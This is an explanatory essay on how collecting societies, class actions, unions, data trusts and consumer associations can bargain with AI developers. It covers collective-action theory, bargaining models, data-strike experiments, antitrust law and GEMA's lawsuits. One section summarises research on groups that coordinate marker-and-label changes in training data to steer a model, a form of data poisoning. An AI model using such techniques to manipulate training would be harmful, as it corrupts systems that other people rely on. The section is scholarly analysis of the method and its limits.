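# Collective bargaining with AI developers: collecting societies, unions, data trusts, consumer associations and class actions

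## Why many small claimants need someone to bargain for them

Collective bargaining is negotiation by one body on behalf of many people. In its familiar form, a trade union negotiates pay and hours with an employer, but the idea also covers a songwriters' society that sells licences to radio stations and, more loosely, a lawsuit that a few people bring on behalf of thousands. People with claims against AI developers (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models and offer them to others) have begun to use the same methods. These claimants include writers whose books were used to train models, actors whose voices a model can imitate, people who use chatbots, and workers who label data.

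Collecting societies, class actions, unions, consumer associations and data trusts can each act as an intermediary, which gathers such claims from many people and bargains or sues on them. Most of the claims are small, and the companies on the other side are few and large. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a small group of firms that each control some combination of computing power, cloud services, data, models and distribution channels.

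### How one developer reaches millions of people

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers with no useful content. The developer assembles training data from books, web pages, computer code, pictures, recordings and sometimes the logs of users' own conversations. Software then feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers so that its predictions improve slightly. After a vast number of repetitions the developer stops, and the final numbers are the model's weights. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Outputs are whatever the model produces in use, such as an answer, an image or a spoken sentence.

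Legal disputes depend on whether the complaint is about the training data, the weights or the outputs. A novelist may object that a developer copied her book into its training data, even if the model never repeats a line of it. She may argue that the weights contain a copy, since some models can reproduce long passages of their training text. Or she may complain that an output resembles her book too closely. The remedies also differ. A developer can delete a folder of pirated books in minutes, but this doesn't change the weights, and the reliable way to remove the books' influence is to train again without them. A filter can block an output without changing the data or the weights.

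Actors usually complain about what AI systems produce. A system can use a recording of an actor's voice to generate sentences she never spoke, and a studio might use those instead of hiring her.

AI developers affect jobs less directly, normally through employers. Marciniak points out that a few providers can standardise how workplaces measure performance and use automated recommendations in hiring, scheduling and dismissal, while the employer responsible for a decision may be unable to inspect the system. The number of jobs that disappear is much less certain. The studies of industrial robots that Marciniak reviews found lost jobs and lower wages in exposed American towns, no comparable fall in total local employment in Germany, and higher employment in Japan.

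Users accept terms of service that they cannot negotiate, and they often supply data in return for the service. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) describes billions of such exchanges, each of which looks trivial to the person making it. Threatening to leave gives users little leverage. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that neither creators nor users can simply bargain alone or go elsewhere, and that better ways to price each person's data would not by themselves correct the imbalance of power.

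An AI developer's conduct can affect some people severely, such as a narrator who loses her livelihood to synthetic voices. But there is also a larger group, which we can call the affected public, whose members each feel only a small effect. This group has the most trouble defending itself.

### Olson's argument

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation of that trouble in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people with a shared interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal. Social scientists of the time commonly assumed that they would, much as one person acts for herself.

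*Class Action Lawsuits* (2018), a Congressional Research Service primer for the US Congress, gives the example of a company that wrongs a million people and costs each of them $30. A lawsuit would cost $2 million and would certainly succeed. The group has $30 million at stake, fifteen times the cost of the suit, but no member will spend $2 million to recover $30. The amounts were similar in a real case, *Carnegie v. Household International, Inc* (2004), which involved high-interest loans against tax refunds and 17 million borrowers with claims of roughly $15 to $30 each. Judge Richard Posner wrote that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30," so without a class action the realistic number of suits was zero.

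If the million people each put in $2, they could pay for the lawsuit and end up $28 better off. But if only those who join can recover, they first have to find one another, and at $30 each the suit loses money until more than 66,666 people have signed up. Whoever starts recruiting bears a cost with no assurance of reaching that number. If the suit instead seeks something that everyone would enjoy, such as an order to stop the practice, a member can also reason that the others will either raise the money without her $2 or fail to raise it even with her $2, so she may as well keep it. This is the free rider problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* (2025) finds a clear statement of it as early as David Hume, who observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the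 rest.

Olson gave three reasons why larger groups find it harder to act together. Each member's share of the gain shrinks as the group grows. One member, or a few, are less likely to gain enough to bear the cost for everybody. Organising also becomes more expensive, since there are more people to reach and more bargaining over who pays. He called a large group "latent" if no member would notice whether any other had contributed. He thought such a group acts only when it has a "selective incentive", something that rewards or penalises members individually. For instance, a union might offer members cheaper insurance, or the law might let it require them to pay dues. Olson listed consumers, taxpayers, white-collar workers and migrant farm labourers among the groups that "suffer in silence".

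The company in the example has the whole $30 million at stake, so it gains by spending any smaller sum that would defeat the claim, and it doesn't need to persuade anyone else to contribute. The same asymmetry exists in politics, which makes it less likely that legislators will protect a public that hasn't organised. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a regulated company has a very large stake in the wording of a new technology law, while each voter has little, even where the total effect on voters is large. Vincent and colleagues also doubt that regulation alone will be enough, because AI companies have political resources and rules are difficult to coordinate across countries.

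Oliver and Marwell (1988) criticise Olson's claim about group size in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*. They accept his logic where the cost of a shared good rises with the number of people who enjoy it, but point out that many goods cost the same however many people benefit. A bridge is one example, and a campaign to change the law is close to one. For such goods a larger group may do better, because it is more likely to include someone with both the money and the motive to act. In their example, one person in a hundred would pay the full cost alone, so the chance that a group of *n* people contains at least one such person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10 percent for ten people, 63 percent for a hundred and nearly 100 percent for a thousand. Group size makes no difference if the good is so expensive that nobody in the group could or would pay for it.

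Olson had considered the possibility in a footnote, but he thought it trivial in practice and added that a lone provider would supply far less than the group as a whole would want. That seems too dismissive for AI. A ruling on whether developers may train on copyrighted books costs about the same to win whether it helps one publisher or every writer in the country, so a single large publisher may well fight for it. But the publisher can also settle privately before judgment, leaving the others with no ruling to rely on. The cost of paying writers, unlike the cost of winning a ruling, grows with the number of people, because someone has to find them, work out who owns what and send the money. Oliver and Marwell's correction therefore explains why test cases get brought, but gives much less reason to expect that everyone affected will be paid.

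A second objection is that people are less selfish than the model assumes. They care about fairness and about what others think of them, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that managed shared natural resources without state control or private ownership. Experiments find such cooperation too, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the motive to cooperate weakens as groups get larger. It is therefore likely to be very weak among a large affected public made up of strangers.

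### Four jobs, and who may speak for whom

An intermediary overcomes these obstacles only if it does four jobs:

1. It obtains a mandate, the legal basis on which it speaks for others. This may be membership, an assignment of rights, a vote in a workplace, certification by a court or a statute.
2. It creates leverage, something it can withhold or impose that would cost the developer something.
3. It strikes a deal and enforces it. The deal may concern money, or it may limit what the developer does with people's data and what its systems do.
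4. It shares out the result among the people it represents.

A mandate can be opt-in or opt-out. An opt-in mandate binds only those who join. It respects individual choice but faces Olson's problem, because the intermediary must recruit people one at a time for a benefit that each may think too small to bother with. An opt-out mandate binds everyone in the group who does not leave. This makes the intermediary's job easier, since people who do nothing stay in, but it can bind people who have never heard of the intermediary.

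A vote offers a middle course between voluntary and compulsory membership. Olson noticed that a worker who would not pay union dues voluntarily may still vote to make everyone pay them, because voting takes so little effort that people hardly notice it. *Market Design for AI* (2026) leaves open whether an intermediary representing creators against AI companies, once it exists, can rely on voluntary participation or whether creators must be legally required to join.

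Joint bargaining also carries a legal risk, because sellers who agree on a price look like a cartel. *Market Design for AI* notes that collective bargaining bodies probably need an exemption from antitrust law, which similar existing American copyright schemes generally have. Vincent and colleagues want regulators to declare joint bargaining by creators lawful, though they concede that a labour cartel could also harm markets.

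### The five institutions

A collecting society licenses the copyrights of many owners together and divides the fees according to records or estimates of whose works were used. Owners usually authorise it by joining and assigning it their rights, and in some countries a statute extends its licences to non-members unless they opt out. It can refuse a licence for its whole catalogue or sue over unlicensed use.

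In a class action, a few named people sue for a whole group, and the result binds the group. A judge decides whether they can represent it. Under the American federal rule, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Class Actions*, the group must be too large for everyone to join the suit individually, and its members must share legal or factual questions. The named plaintiffs must have typical claims and protect the others fairly. The group has leverage because the defendant might have to pay everyone at once, as in the case that book authors settled with Anthropic in 2025. The members then divide the money under a plan that the court oversees.

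A union represents its members and often, after winning a majority vote, the workers who voted against it as well. It can call a strike, and it enforces its contract through grievances and arbitration, so workers benefit mainly through better terms rather than payments. It usually bargains with an employer or film studio that uses AI, and only sometimes with an AI developer.

A consumer association acts for buyers and users, most of whom are not its members. Its power to sue typically comes from a statute that lets approved bodies bring cases on behalf of consumers generally. EU law calls such a case a representative action and the approved body a qualified entity. The association can seek a court order against an unfair practice, which benefits every user, and in some cases it can seek money for them.

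A data trust pools many people's data rights under trustees who owe them a duty of loyalty. It represents only people who opt in. Its leverage comes from controlling access to the pooled data, which the trustees can license on conditions or refuse to license. They can pass any income to the members or spend it on purposes the members share. There are far fewer working examples of data trusts to learn from than of unions or class actions.

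### The principal-agent problem

All these bodies act for people who cannot easily monitor them. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when an agent knows more than the people it acts for (the principals) and has interests of its own. The Congressional Research Service observes that in the $30 example, a class member can win at most $30, while the lawyers may earn a large fee. The member has little reason to read the settlement, and the lawyers have some reason to accept one that is bad for the class but pays them well.

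The tax-loan case shows how this can happen. In 1999 one of the plaintiffs agreed to settle the claims of all 17 million borrowers for $25 million, or about $1.47 each. A trial judge approved the deal, but the appeals court reversed that decision because it worried that the defendants, who wanted to pay little, and the class lawyers, who wanted their fees, might have colluded. A second trial judge then found the settlement unfair, and the case went on with a new named plaintiff and new lawyers.

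Lawyers share this conflict with other representatives. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports artists' complaints that large rightsholders negotiate AI licences without consulting them and keep the terms obscure. It also warns that an organisation's interests may differ from those of the writers it claims to represent.

All members of an intermediary would gain from closer scrutiny of the agent acting for them, but each would rather someone else did the work, so the free-rider problem Olson described also arises within the intermediary. Olson took some comfort that organisations often perish if they do nothing for their members. This risk constrains a union somewhat, because its members can stop paying dues or vote out its leaders, but it does little to constrain a class lawyer, whose clients pay no dues and may not know they are clients.

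## Where a group's bargaining power over an AI developer comes from

A mandate lets an intermediary speak for people, but it gives an AI developer no reason to offer them anything. The developer will pay, or change what its systems do, only if refusing would leave it worse off than agreeing. Economists often analyse such negotiations with a model that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950.

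### Outside options and the gain from a deal

Suppose a licence to a group's data is worth V to a developer, which pays T for it. Without a deal, each side falls back on its outside option. The group gets g, perhaps by selling to somebody else, and the developer gets d, perhaps by training on other data. The gain from the deal is V − g − d, the value that exists only if they agree. Nash's solution is the payment that maximises

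(T − g)^α × (V − T − d)^(1−α)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Solving for T gives

T = g + α(V − g − d)

The group gets its outside option plus a share α of the gain, and the developer keeps the rest. Nash's original version split the gain equally (α = ½). Later versions let α vary, and economists often interpret it as patience. A group with savings and good lawyers can withstand a long dispute, so it gets a larger share.

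Say the licence is worth 100, the developer could earn 60 with other data, and the group could sell elsewhere for 10. The gain from a deal is 30, so at α = ½ the group gets its 10 plus half the gain, or 25. If the developer's alternative drops from 60 to 40, the group gets 35. The group also gets 35 if the developer's alternative stays at 60 but another buyer would pay the group 30. Lawsuits, strikes and boycotts mostly work by making the developer's alternative worse.

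### A pool of 10,000 creators

Creators can get more by bargaining together when each extra contribution is worth less to the developer than the one before. Suppose data from n creators is worth √n, so data from 10,000 creators is worth 100. If 9,999 have already signed, the last one adds only about 0.005 and gets half of that if she and the developer split the gain equally (α = ½). If all 10,000 make separate deals on these terms, each paid as if she were the last to sign, they get about 25 in total. If they bargain together, the developer has no data without them, so they get half of 100, which is 50.

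When only half of the creators join the pool, the developer can still train on the other 5,000 creators' data, which is worth 70.7. If the pool withholds its data, the developer loses 29.3. The pool members' contributions, valued one at a time, add up to 25, so pooling gains them very little.

| Share of creators in the pool | Cost to the developer if the pool withholds | Payment to the pool | Payment to the same people in separate deals |
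|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 29.3 | 14.6 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 68.4 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
| 99% | 90.0 | 45.0 | 24.8 |
| 100% | 100.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |

Bargaining together helps the creators because their data are substitutes for one another. When they negotiate separately, the developer can tell each creator that it already has everyone else's data. If each person's data were unique and the values added up, a joint deal would bring in no more than separate deals, apart from what it saved on lawyers and negotiators.

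Near-complete coverage is also hard to maintain. If 9,900 creators withhold their data, the developer has only 100 suppliers left, and one creator who left the pool would add about 0.05, ten times her usual contribution. The developer can therefore afford to pay her well to leave. This is Olson's free-rider problem again, and it gets worse as the pool gets stronger.

Free data weakens the pool in the same way as creators who refuse to join. Suppose the developer also has public-domain text as useful as the work of 10,000 creators. A pool of all 10,000 living creators could then get 20.7, compared with 17.7 from separate deals. The advantage of pooling falls from 100 percent to 17 percent, even though all of them have joined.

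### Experiments with withholding data

Researchers first used recommender systems to study how much a real developer would miss the data. *Data Leverage* (2020) defines a data strike as people withholding or deleting their data so that an organisation has less of it to train and run its technology. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated such strikes with MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They removed the ratings of a random group of users, retrained the recommender, and measured what share of the films people liked still appeared near the top of their lists. The strikers kept using the service but saw films ranked by average rating, because the system had no ratings from them.

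In a dataset of 6,040 users and a million ratings, a strike by 30 percent of users lowered the score from 77.4 to 76.7 percent. A boycott of the same size, in which people also stopped using the service, lowered it to 53.9 percent. Ranking films by average rating, without personalisation, scored about 76 percent, so the strike removed half of the benefit of personalisation. In a dataset of 20 million ratings, a 30 percent strike removed 37 percent of that benefit, and most of the loss fell on the strikers. Users who did not strike lost 4.2 percent of the benefit, compared with 25.4 percent in the smaller dataset.

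This is discouraging for writers. A novelist who keeps her book out of a language model's training data does not make her own use of the model noticeably worse. Her leverage depends on the effect on other users, which nearly vanished in the larger dataset. Groups with unusual data have more leverage. When half of the horror fans in the simulation went on strike, the remaining horror fans lost about seven times as much accuracy as other users, but their loss was still only 0.24 percent.

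In *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?*, Vincent and Hecht (2021) proposed giving data to a competitor instead of withholding it. They simulated a large company and a small rival on four tasks: predicting film ratings, recommending Pinterest content, classifying images and detecting toxic comments. Data from 20 percent of users took the rival at least 80 percent of the way from a crude baseline to the best performance. This implies that a large company that lost 80 percent of its users' data would keep roughly 80 percent of its lead over the baseline. In the √n example, a fifth of the data provides only 45 percent of the value, so that example probably overstates how much a data strike would hurt the company.

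Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested this more directly on language models. They took FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web text, and removed every site that barred AI crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) as of January 2025. This cut the text by 8 percent. They then trained one model from scratch on the full collection and another on the reduced version, each with 1.5 billion parameters. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5 percent and the other averaged 42.8 percent. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well cut about another 4 percent of the text, and a model trained on what remained averaged 42.6 percent.

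Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to republication. Passages from *The New York Times* remained in the reduced collection because other sites had copied them, and the facts in a news story usually appear elsewhere too. But the models were small and weak. Both scored 32 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing would give about 25. The experiment might therefore have missed differences that matter in a much stronger model. It also did not cover chatbots that look up current news and so need new articles. Still, the result suggests that news publishers would gain little bargaining power by withholding their archives from general training. Medical publishers seem to have more, because adding their restricted material back late in training noticeably improved the model.

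Synthetic data is another possible substitute. *Market Design for AI* models a market in which ordinary creators rely increasingly on AI, so their work becomes more alike and shares the same errors. If the original creators leave, even an unlimited supply of this work cannot raise the AI's accuracy above a fixed ceiling. That should eventually make original work valuable, but the developer in the paper's model cares only about immediate profit and pays all creators the same price, so the price does not rise enough to bring them back. The result depends on nobody filtering out the errors, so it applies less to programming or mathematics, where a developer can generate exercises and check the answers automatically.

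Rival developers can weaken or strengthen a group's bargaining power. Vincent and colleagues note in their 2025 paper on collective bargaining that AI companies train on the outputs of one another's models. If one developer pays for data and a competitor then learns much of the same material from that developer's model, the data is worth less to the developer that paid. But if the group can keep its data from anyone who hasn't paid, it can offer the data to a competitor of the developer it is bargaining with, and that developer has to consider what happens if the competitor gets it.

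### Data already copied and the right to refuse

Withholding data affects only future training. If a website blocks a developer's crawler, the developer can keep using any copy it already has unless the law forbids it. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that supplies much of the web text used in AI training, follows a site's instructions only at the time of collection, so Fan and colleagues had to filter its older pages again. People who produce new material have more bargaining power, because old data loses value as language and knowledge change, and developers need new data to replace it.

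For material that a developer has already copied, the threat of a lawsuit can replace the threat to withhold. Suppose creators have a probability q of winning damages D, and a trial would cost each side c. Without a deal, the creators expect to gain qD − c and the developer expects to lose qD + c, so settling saves the two sides 2c in total. If they split this saving equally (α = ½), the payment is qD. Creators with a 40 percent chance of winning $100 million would settle for $40 million, and with a 10 percent chance they would settle for $10 million, however useful their work was in training. Statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss, strengthen the threat by raising D. A possible court order against using the model would also strengthen it, because the developer would risk losing the model's value as well as paying damages.

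American law leaves q uncertain. Fair use allows people to use copyrighted works without permission in some circumstances. *Market Design for AI* contrasts two rulings from 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge found that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but did not extend this to books it had downloaded from pirate sites. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge accepted Meta's use of pirated books as fair use, but stressed that better evidence from the authors who sued could have changed the result.

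The European Union gives rightsholders a clearer right to refuse. Anyone may mine text and data they can lawfully access unless the rightsholder has opted out in machine-readable form, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect these opt-outs. Few websites opt out. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined 3.4 million sites in five countries in October 2026. The share opting out of AI training ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic. Large news sites are far more likely to refuse. Lawenda cites a finding that 48 percent of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

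Default settings chosen by website platforms and hosting companies, rather than individual decisions, produced 78 percent of the Czech opt-outs. Across the five countries, an opt-out that a provider switched on by default covered 60 to 95 percent of its sites, while one that owners had to switch on themselves covered at most 2.1 percent. A platform could therefore reach in a day coverage that a writers' group might never achieve by recruiting members. But changing a setting does not give the platform a mandate to negotiate, and website owners often do not own the rights to what appears on their sites.

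### Changing the data instead of withholding it

A small group may be able to influence a model by altering its data in a coordinated way. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) shows when this succeeds. Members add a rare marker to their data, such as an unusual character in a résumé, and pair it with the label they want the system to assign. The system learns the association and then gives that label to résumés that contain the marker.

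Let a be the fraction of people who take part and u the fraction of ordinary data in which the marker already appears. Let Δ, between 0 and 1, measure how strongly the ordinary data favours a different label. For a system that learns the best possible rule from its data, the success rate is at least

1 − ((1 − a)/a) × Δ × u

Suppose one person in a thousand takes part, the marker appears in one ordinary résumé in 100,000, and Δ has its maximum value of 1. The formula then guarantees a success rate of about 99 percent. If the marker instead appears in one ordinary résumé in a thousand, the formula guarantees almost nothing. A small group can succeed because its résumés compete only with the few others that contain the marker.

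Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, training a language model more than 2,000 times to tag them with ten computing skills. Participants achieved near-perfect success by altering fewer than a hundred résumés when they could change both the text and the label, but needed a few hundred when they could change only the text.

Later work has made the theory more realistic. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) extends it to music recommendation, where coordinated changes to playlists can promote a song even though participants do not control the data the system later uses to make recommendations. *Sync or Sink* (2025) examines groups whose members carry out the plan imperfectly, and concludes that organisers may do better with a small, well-coordinated group than with a larger, less reliable one. Groups can also interfere with each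 other. In the experiments of *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), moving participants from one group to another raised the second group's guaranteed success and lowered the first's.

None of this helps if the developer does not train on the altered data, and *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that it will. A developer can discard suspicious examples or buy its data elsewhere. Coordinated data changes also give workers little power when too many people are competing for the same jobs. *Contesting Algorithmic Systems*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, finds that ride-hailing drivers have little or no leverage when there is a surplus of them, although taking shifts can help. Planting markers is also hard to use in bargaining, because a group cannot easily threaten the developer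 with it unless the group announces it, and that tells the developer what to filter out.

### The case for bargaining over information

Vincent and colleagues give a broader economic argument for collective bargaining. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and its producers need some form of scarcity to earn a living. Copyright, secrecy and market power provide that scarcity, and governments pay for some information directly. Information has also kept some of its value because it was hard to find and interpret. AI removes much of that difficulty, and the companies with the most capital are best placed to profit. Producers may respond by publishing less or keeping more of their work secret.

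Vincent and colleagues therefore want trusted representatives to hold large pools of information and release them on negotiated terms. The terms could cover which applications are allowed, what the developer must report and how much it pays contributors later. They see the alternatives as insufficient. Besides their political doubts about regulation, they think rules alone are unlikely to restore the incentive to produce information for particular communities and regions. Open AI models would not solve the problem either, since the best closed models may stay ahead and even a free model is most useful to people with the capital to exploit it.

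This is a good explanation of why individual sellers get so little, but the proposal depends on closing the routes by which developers get information without negotiating, which the paper recommends that producers do as far as they can. The republished news articles in Fan and colleagues' experiment show how difficult that would be. A powerful pool could also charge researchers and small developers too much. Vincent and colleagues suggest that intermediaries could contribute to a data commons under open licences that exclude only market leaders, which would reduce that risk.

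### What economic models predict

*Market Design for AI* shows how a joint negotiator could make both sides better off. In its simplest case, a creator's work is independent of everyone else's. Each unit of her effort adds 1 to the developer's revenue, and h units cost her h²/2. One unit is efficient and creates a net gain of ½. But if the developer sets the price per unit, the creator supplies effort equal to that price, so the developer earns h and pays h². The developer's best price is ½, at which she supplies half the efficient effort. She gains ⅛, the developer gains ¼, and the remaining ⅛ is lost.

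An intermediary can replace the single price with a two-part contract. The creator gets 1 for each extra unit of effort, which leads her to supply the efficient amount, and a fixed sum then divides the gain. If α = ½ and neither side has any other option, each ends up with ¼, which doubles the creator's gain at no loss to the developer. This matters most for original creators. Without an intermediary, they supply about half the efficient effort, compared with about 79 percent in a large market of creators who all follow the same conventions. The paper calls this difference the "originality penalty."

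These results assume that the intermediary knows how much effort and originality each creator contributes and serves the creators faithfully. The model also takes α as given, so it shows how to use bargaining power well once a group has it.

*GenAI vs. Human Creators* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2025) models a platform that must meet a fixed demand for content, using human work and AI-generated material based on it. Creators know their own costs, but the platform does not. If the creators form a union that reports all their costs together, the platform earns no more than before and may earn less. If the platform aims to maximise total welfare, the union leaves welfare unchanged and only moves money towards the creators. That finding offers limited reassurance about commercial AI developers, which mostly pursue profit. Because demand is fixed, the model also leaves out the usual harm from a cartel,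 which is that buyers buy less when prices rise.

A profit-seeking data broker does worse in the same model. The platform signs a contract with the broker before anyone knows the creators' costs, so it cannot shift work to those whose costs turn out to be lowest. The platform's revenue and total welfare are no higher than when a welfare-maximising platform buys directly from creators, and the broker makes no profit. Ai and colleagues conclude that such markets need regulation. Their result also suggests that an intermediary should avoid promising fixed quantities of work before it knows what the work will cost its members.

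### When joint bargaining counts as price-fixing

The pool in the √n example doubles its members' income by ending competition between them, and competition law exists largely to prevent that. The law usually treats freelance writers, photographers and publishers as independent businesses, so they may be running an illegal cartel if they agree on a price for AI training, or agree to refuse licences until developers pay more. The US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and American courts normally treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal even if the price was reasonable. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar prohibition.

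Being poorly paid is no defence under antitrust law. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled against private lawyers in Washington who represented poor defendants and had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. It found that they had broken the law even though there was wide agreement that the fees were too low.

Employees have an exemption from competition law. In the United States, the Clayton Act of 1914 says that human labour "is not a commodity," and together with the Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932 it protects ordinary union activity, including strikes. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result for collective agreements on pay and working conditions in *Albany* (1999).

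Self-employed people in the United States are more likely to qualify for the labour exemption from antitrust law if they are selling labour rather than a product. In 1942 the Supreme Court refused the exemption to fishermen who bargained jointly over the price of their fish. In 2022 a federal appeals court granted it to jockeys in Puerto Rico who sought better pay for their work, even though they were independent contractors. A voice actor negotiating a fee for a recording session therefore probably has a stronger claim to the exemption than a novelist licensing a book she finished ten years ago.

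The European Commission's 2022 guidelines let self-employed people who work alone and rely mainly on their own labour bargain collectively over working conditions if their situation is comparable to that of employees, for instance because one client provides at least half of their work income. The Commission also said it would not intervene when such people bargain with a client that has at least ten staff or annual turnover above €2 million, and any large AI developer exceeds both thresholds. But the guidelines do not cover people who only earn income from an asset, so they fit data labellers and performers better than owners of finished works.

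Since 2021, Australia has allowed businesses with turnover below A$10 million to bargain collectively after filing a short notice. The exemption does not cover collective boycotts, so creators who relied on it could ask a developer for better terms together but could not jointly withhold their work. Withholding work is the main source of leverage in the Nash model.

Several proposals would create a wider safe harbour, meaning specified conduct that the authorities promise not to treat as a violation. Vincent and colleagues would have the US Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice, and their counterparts elsewhere, issue one for joint ventures of information producers. The Protecting Working Musicians Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2023, would let small music creators negotiate jointly with streaming platforms and developers of generative AI. Vincent and colleagues also suggest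 that American states might be able to authorise joint bargaining under a doctrine called Parker immunity. The Supreme Court requires a state that shields private businesses in this way to state its policy clearly and actively supervise them, so a law that merely permits the bargaining would not be enough.

Music licensing shows how a pool can operate without a complete antitrust exemption. In *BMI v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court declined to treat blanket licences as automatically illegal. A blanket licence covers every song in a society's catalogue for one fee. It offered broadcasters something no single songwriter could supply, and songwriters remained free to make their own deals. But the two largest American societies, ASCAP and BMI, have operated under court supervision since 1941. They must license anyone who asks, and a judge can set the fee if negotiations fail, so they cannot withhold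 their music to force a broadcaster to accept their price.

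## Collecting societies and collective licences for AI training

Like ASCAP and BMI, collecting societies in many countries usually have to license anyone who will pay, and an outside body can review the price. GEMA, one of the largest societies, represents composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany and has won two lawsuits against AI developers.

### From a songwriter's signature to her payment

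A songwriter who joins GEMA assigns it the right to license her songs for particular uses, such as broadcasts and concerts. An agreement signed before generative AI existed may not cover training, so GEMA needed a new mandate. PPC Land, a trade news site that examined the full judgment in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno, reports that composers and publishers signed supplementary agreements on AI between September 2024 and October 2025. Co-writers authorised GEMA to seek an injunction on their behalf only in the two weeks before the hearing in March 2026.

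GEMA then publishes a tariff. Under German law, the price should normally depend on how much money the user makes from the works. In September 2024 GEMA proposed charging music-generating AI services 30 percent of their net income. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that GEMA wants fees for training, for outputs that reproduce songs, and for what users later do with those outputs, such as publishing them.

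A developer that finds the tariff too high can challenge it before an arbitration board at the German patent office and then in the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Meanwhile, it can obtain the licence by paying the part of the fee it accepts and depositing the rest. If the service in the example accepts only €1 million of the €3 million, it can start using the songs once it pays €1 million and deposits €2 million. Britain's Copyright Tribunal hears similar disputes. These rules make it hard for a society to hold out for a higher price by refusing a licence. Its main leverage is against developers that use its members' works without applying for a licence, because it can sue them.

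After the developer pays, the society deducts its costs and divides the rest under rules that its members vote on. Radio stations report which songs they play, so music societies can divide the stations' fees by airtime. Offices and schools don't record every page they copy, so societies for books and journals ask a sample of them to keep records and use the results to estimate what the others copied.

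### Dividing a fee for training

AI training produces no comparable record. A developer could list every song in its training data, but the list wouldn't show how much each song contributed to a given output, because the model uses the same weights for every output.

In principle, a developer could measure a work's contribution by retraining the model without it and checking how much worse the new model was. This would take a separate training run for every work, and it can undercount contributions. In the earlier example, where data from n creators is worth √n, removing one of 10,000 creators lowers the value by about 0.005. Crediting every creator with that amount accounts for only 50 of the 100 that their data is worth together. If two websites carry the same article, removing either copy changes nothing, so neither owner gets any credit.

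In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that avoids both problems. It credits each work with the value it adds, averaged over every possible order of adding the works. The credits always sum to the total value, and two identical articles get the same credit. But calculating the credits exactly requires training a model on every possible combination of works, which means more than a million models for 20 works. Researchers can estimate the credits from far fewer models, but a single song's effect on a large model is probably smaller than the random differences between training runs.

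Societies therefore need proxies, and the choice of proxy determines who gets the money. Suppose a poet has published ten books of 10,000 words each and a novelist has published two books of 150,000 words each. If a society pays by title, the poet gets five times as much as the novelist, but if it pays by the word, the novelist gets three times as much. It could also divide the fee according to radio play or book sales, which would favour people who are already successful. Popularity may be a fair guide to which works a model has memorised, since the web contains many copies of popular works. But this method would pay very little to the author of an obscure technical manual, even if the model could not have learned the same material elsewhere.

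Each person's payment may also be very small. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* says that GEMA has more than 100,000 members and also represents over two million rightsholders worldwide. Before costs, a €10 million licence split equally would pay about €100 to each member if only members shared it, or about €5 to each rightsholder if all of them did.

Counting how often a work is used is much easier when an AI system looks the work up than when a model is trained on it. A chatbot that answers questions about the news often retrieves particular articles, and the developer can log each retrieval, just as a radio station logs songs. A collecting society could then divide retrieval fees by actual use and continue to use proxies to divide training fees.

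### GEMA's lawsuits against OpenAI and Suno

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them in response to simple prompts, and the court concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised them. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the judges accepted that a developer cannot easily remove training data from a finished model but still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringements. It might do so by filtering outputs or retraining later versions. The law firm MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

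The Suno case was about music rather than lyrics. GEMA filed it in January 2025, after Suno did not answer repeated requests to take a licence. It concerned "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Suno accepted that its training data included all six works and that it had extracted the recordings from YouTube, which meant bypassing YouTube's copy protection.

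To test the model, GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They repeated each prompt until the model produced a close match. "Atemlos" took 176 attempts and "Big in Japan" 124, while the other four songs took between 4 and 14.

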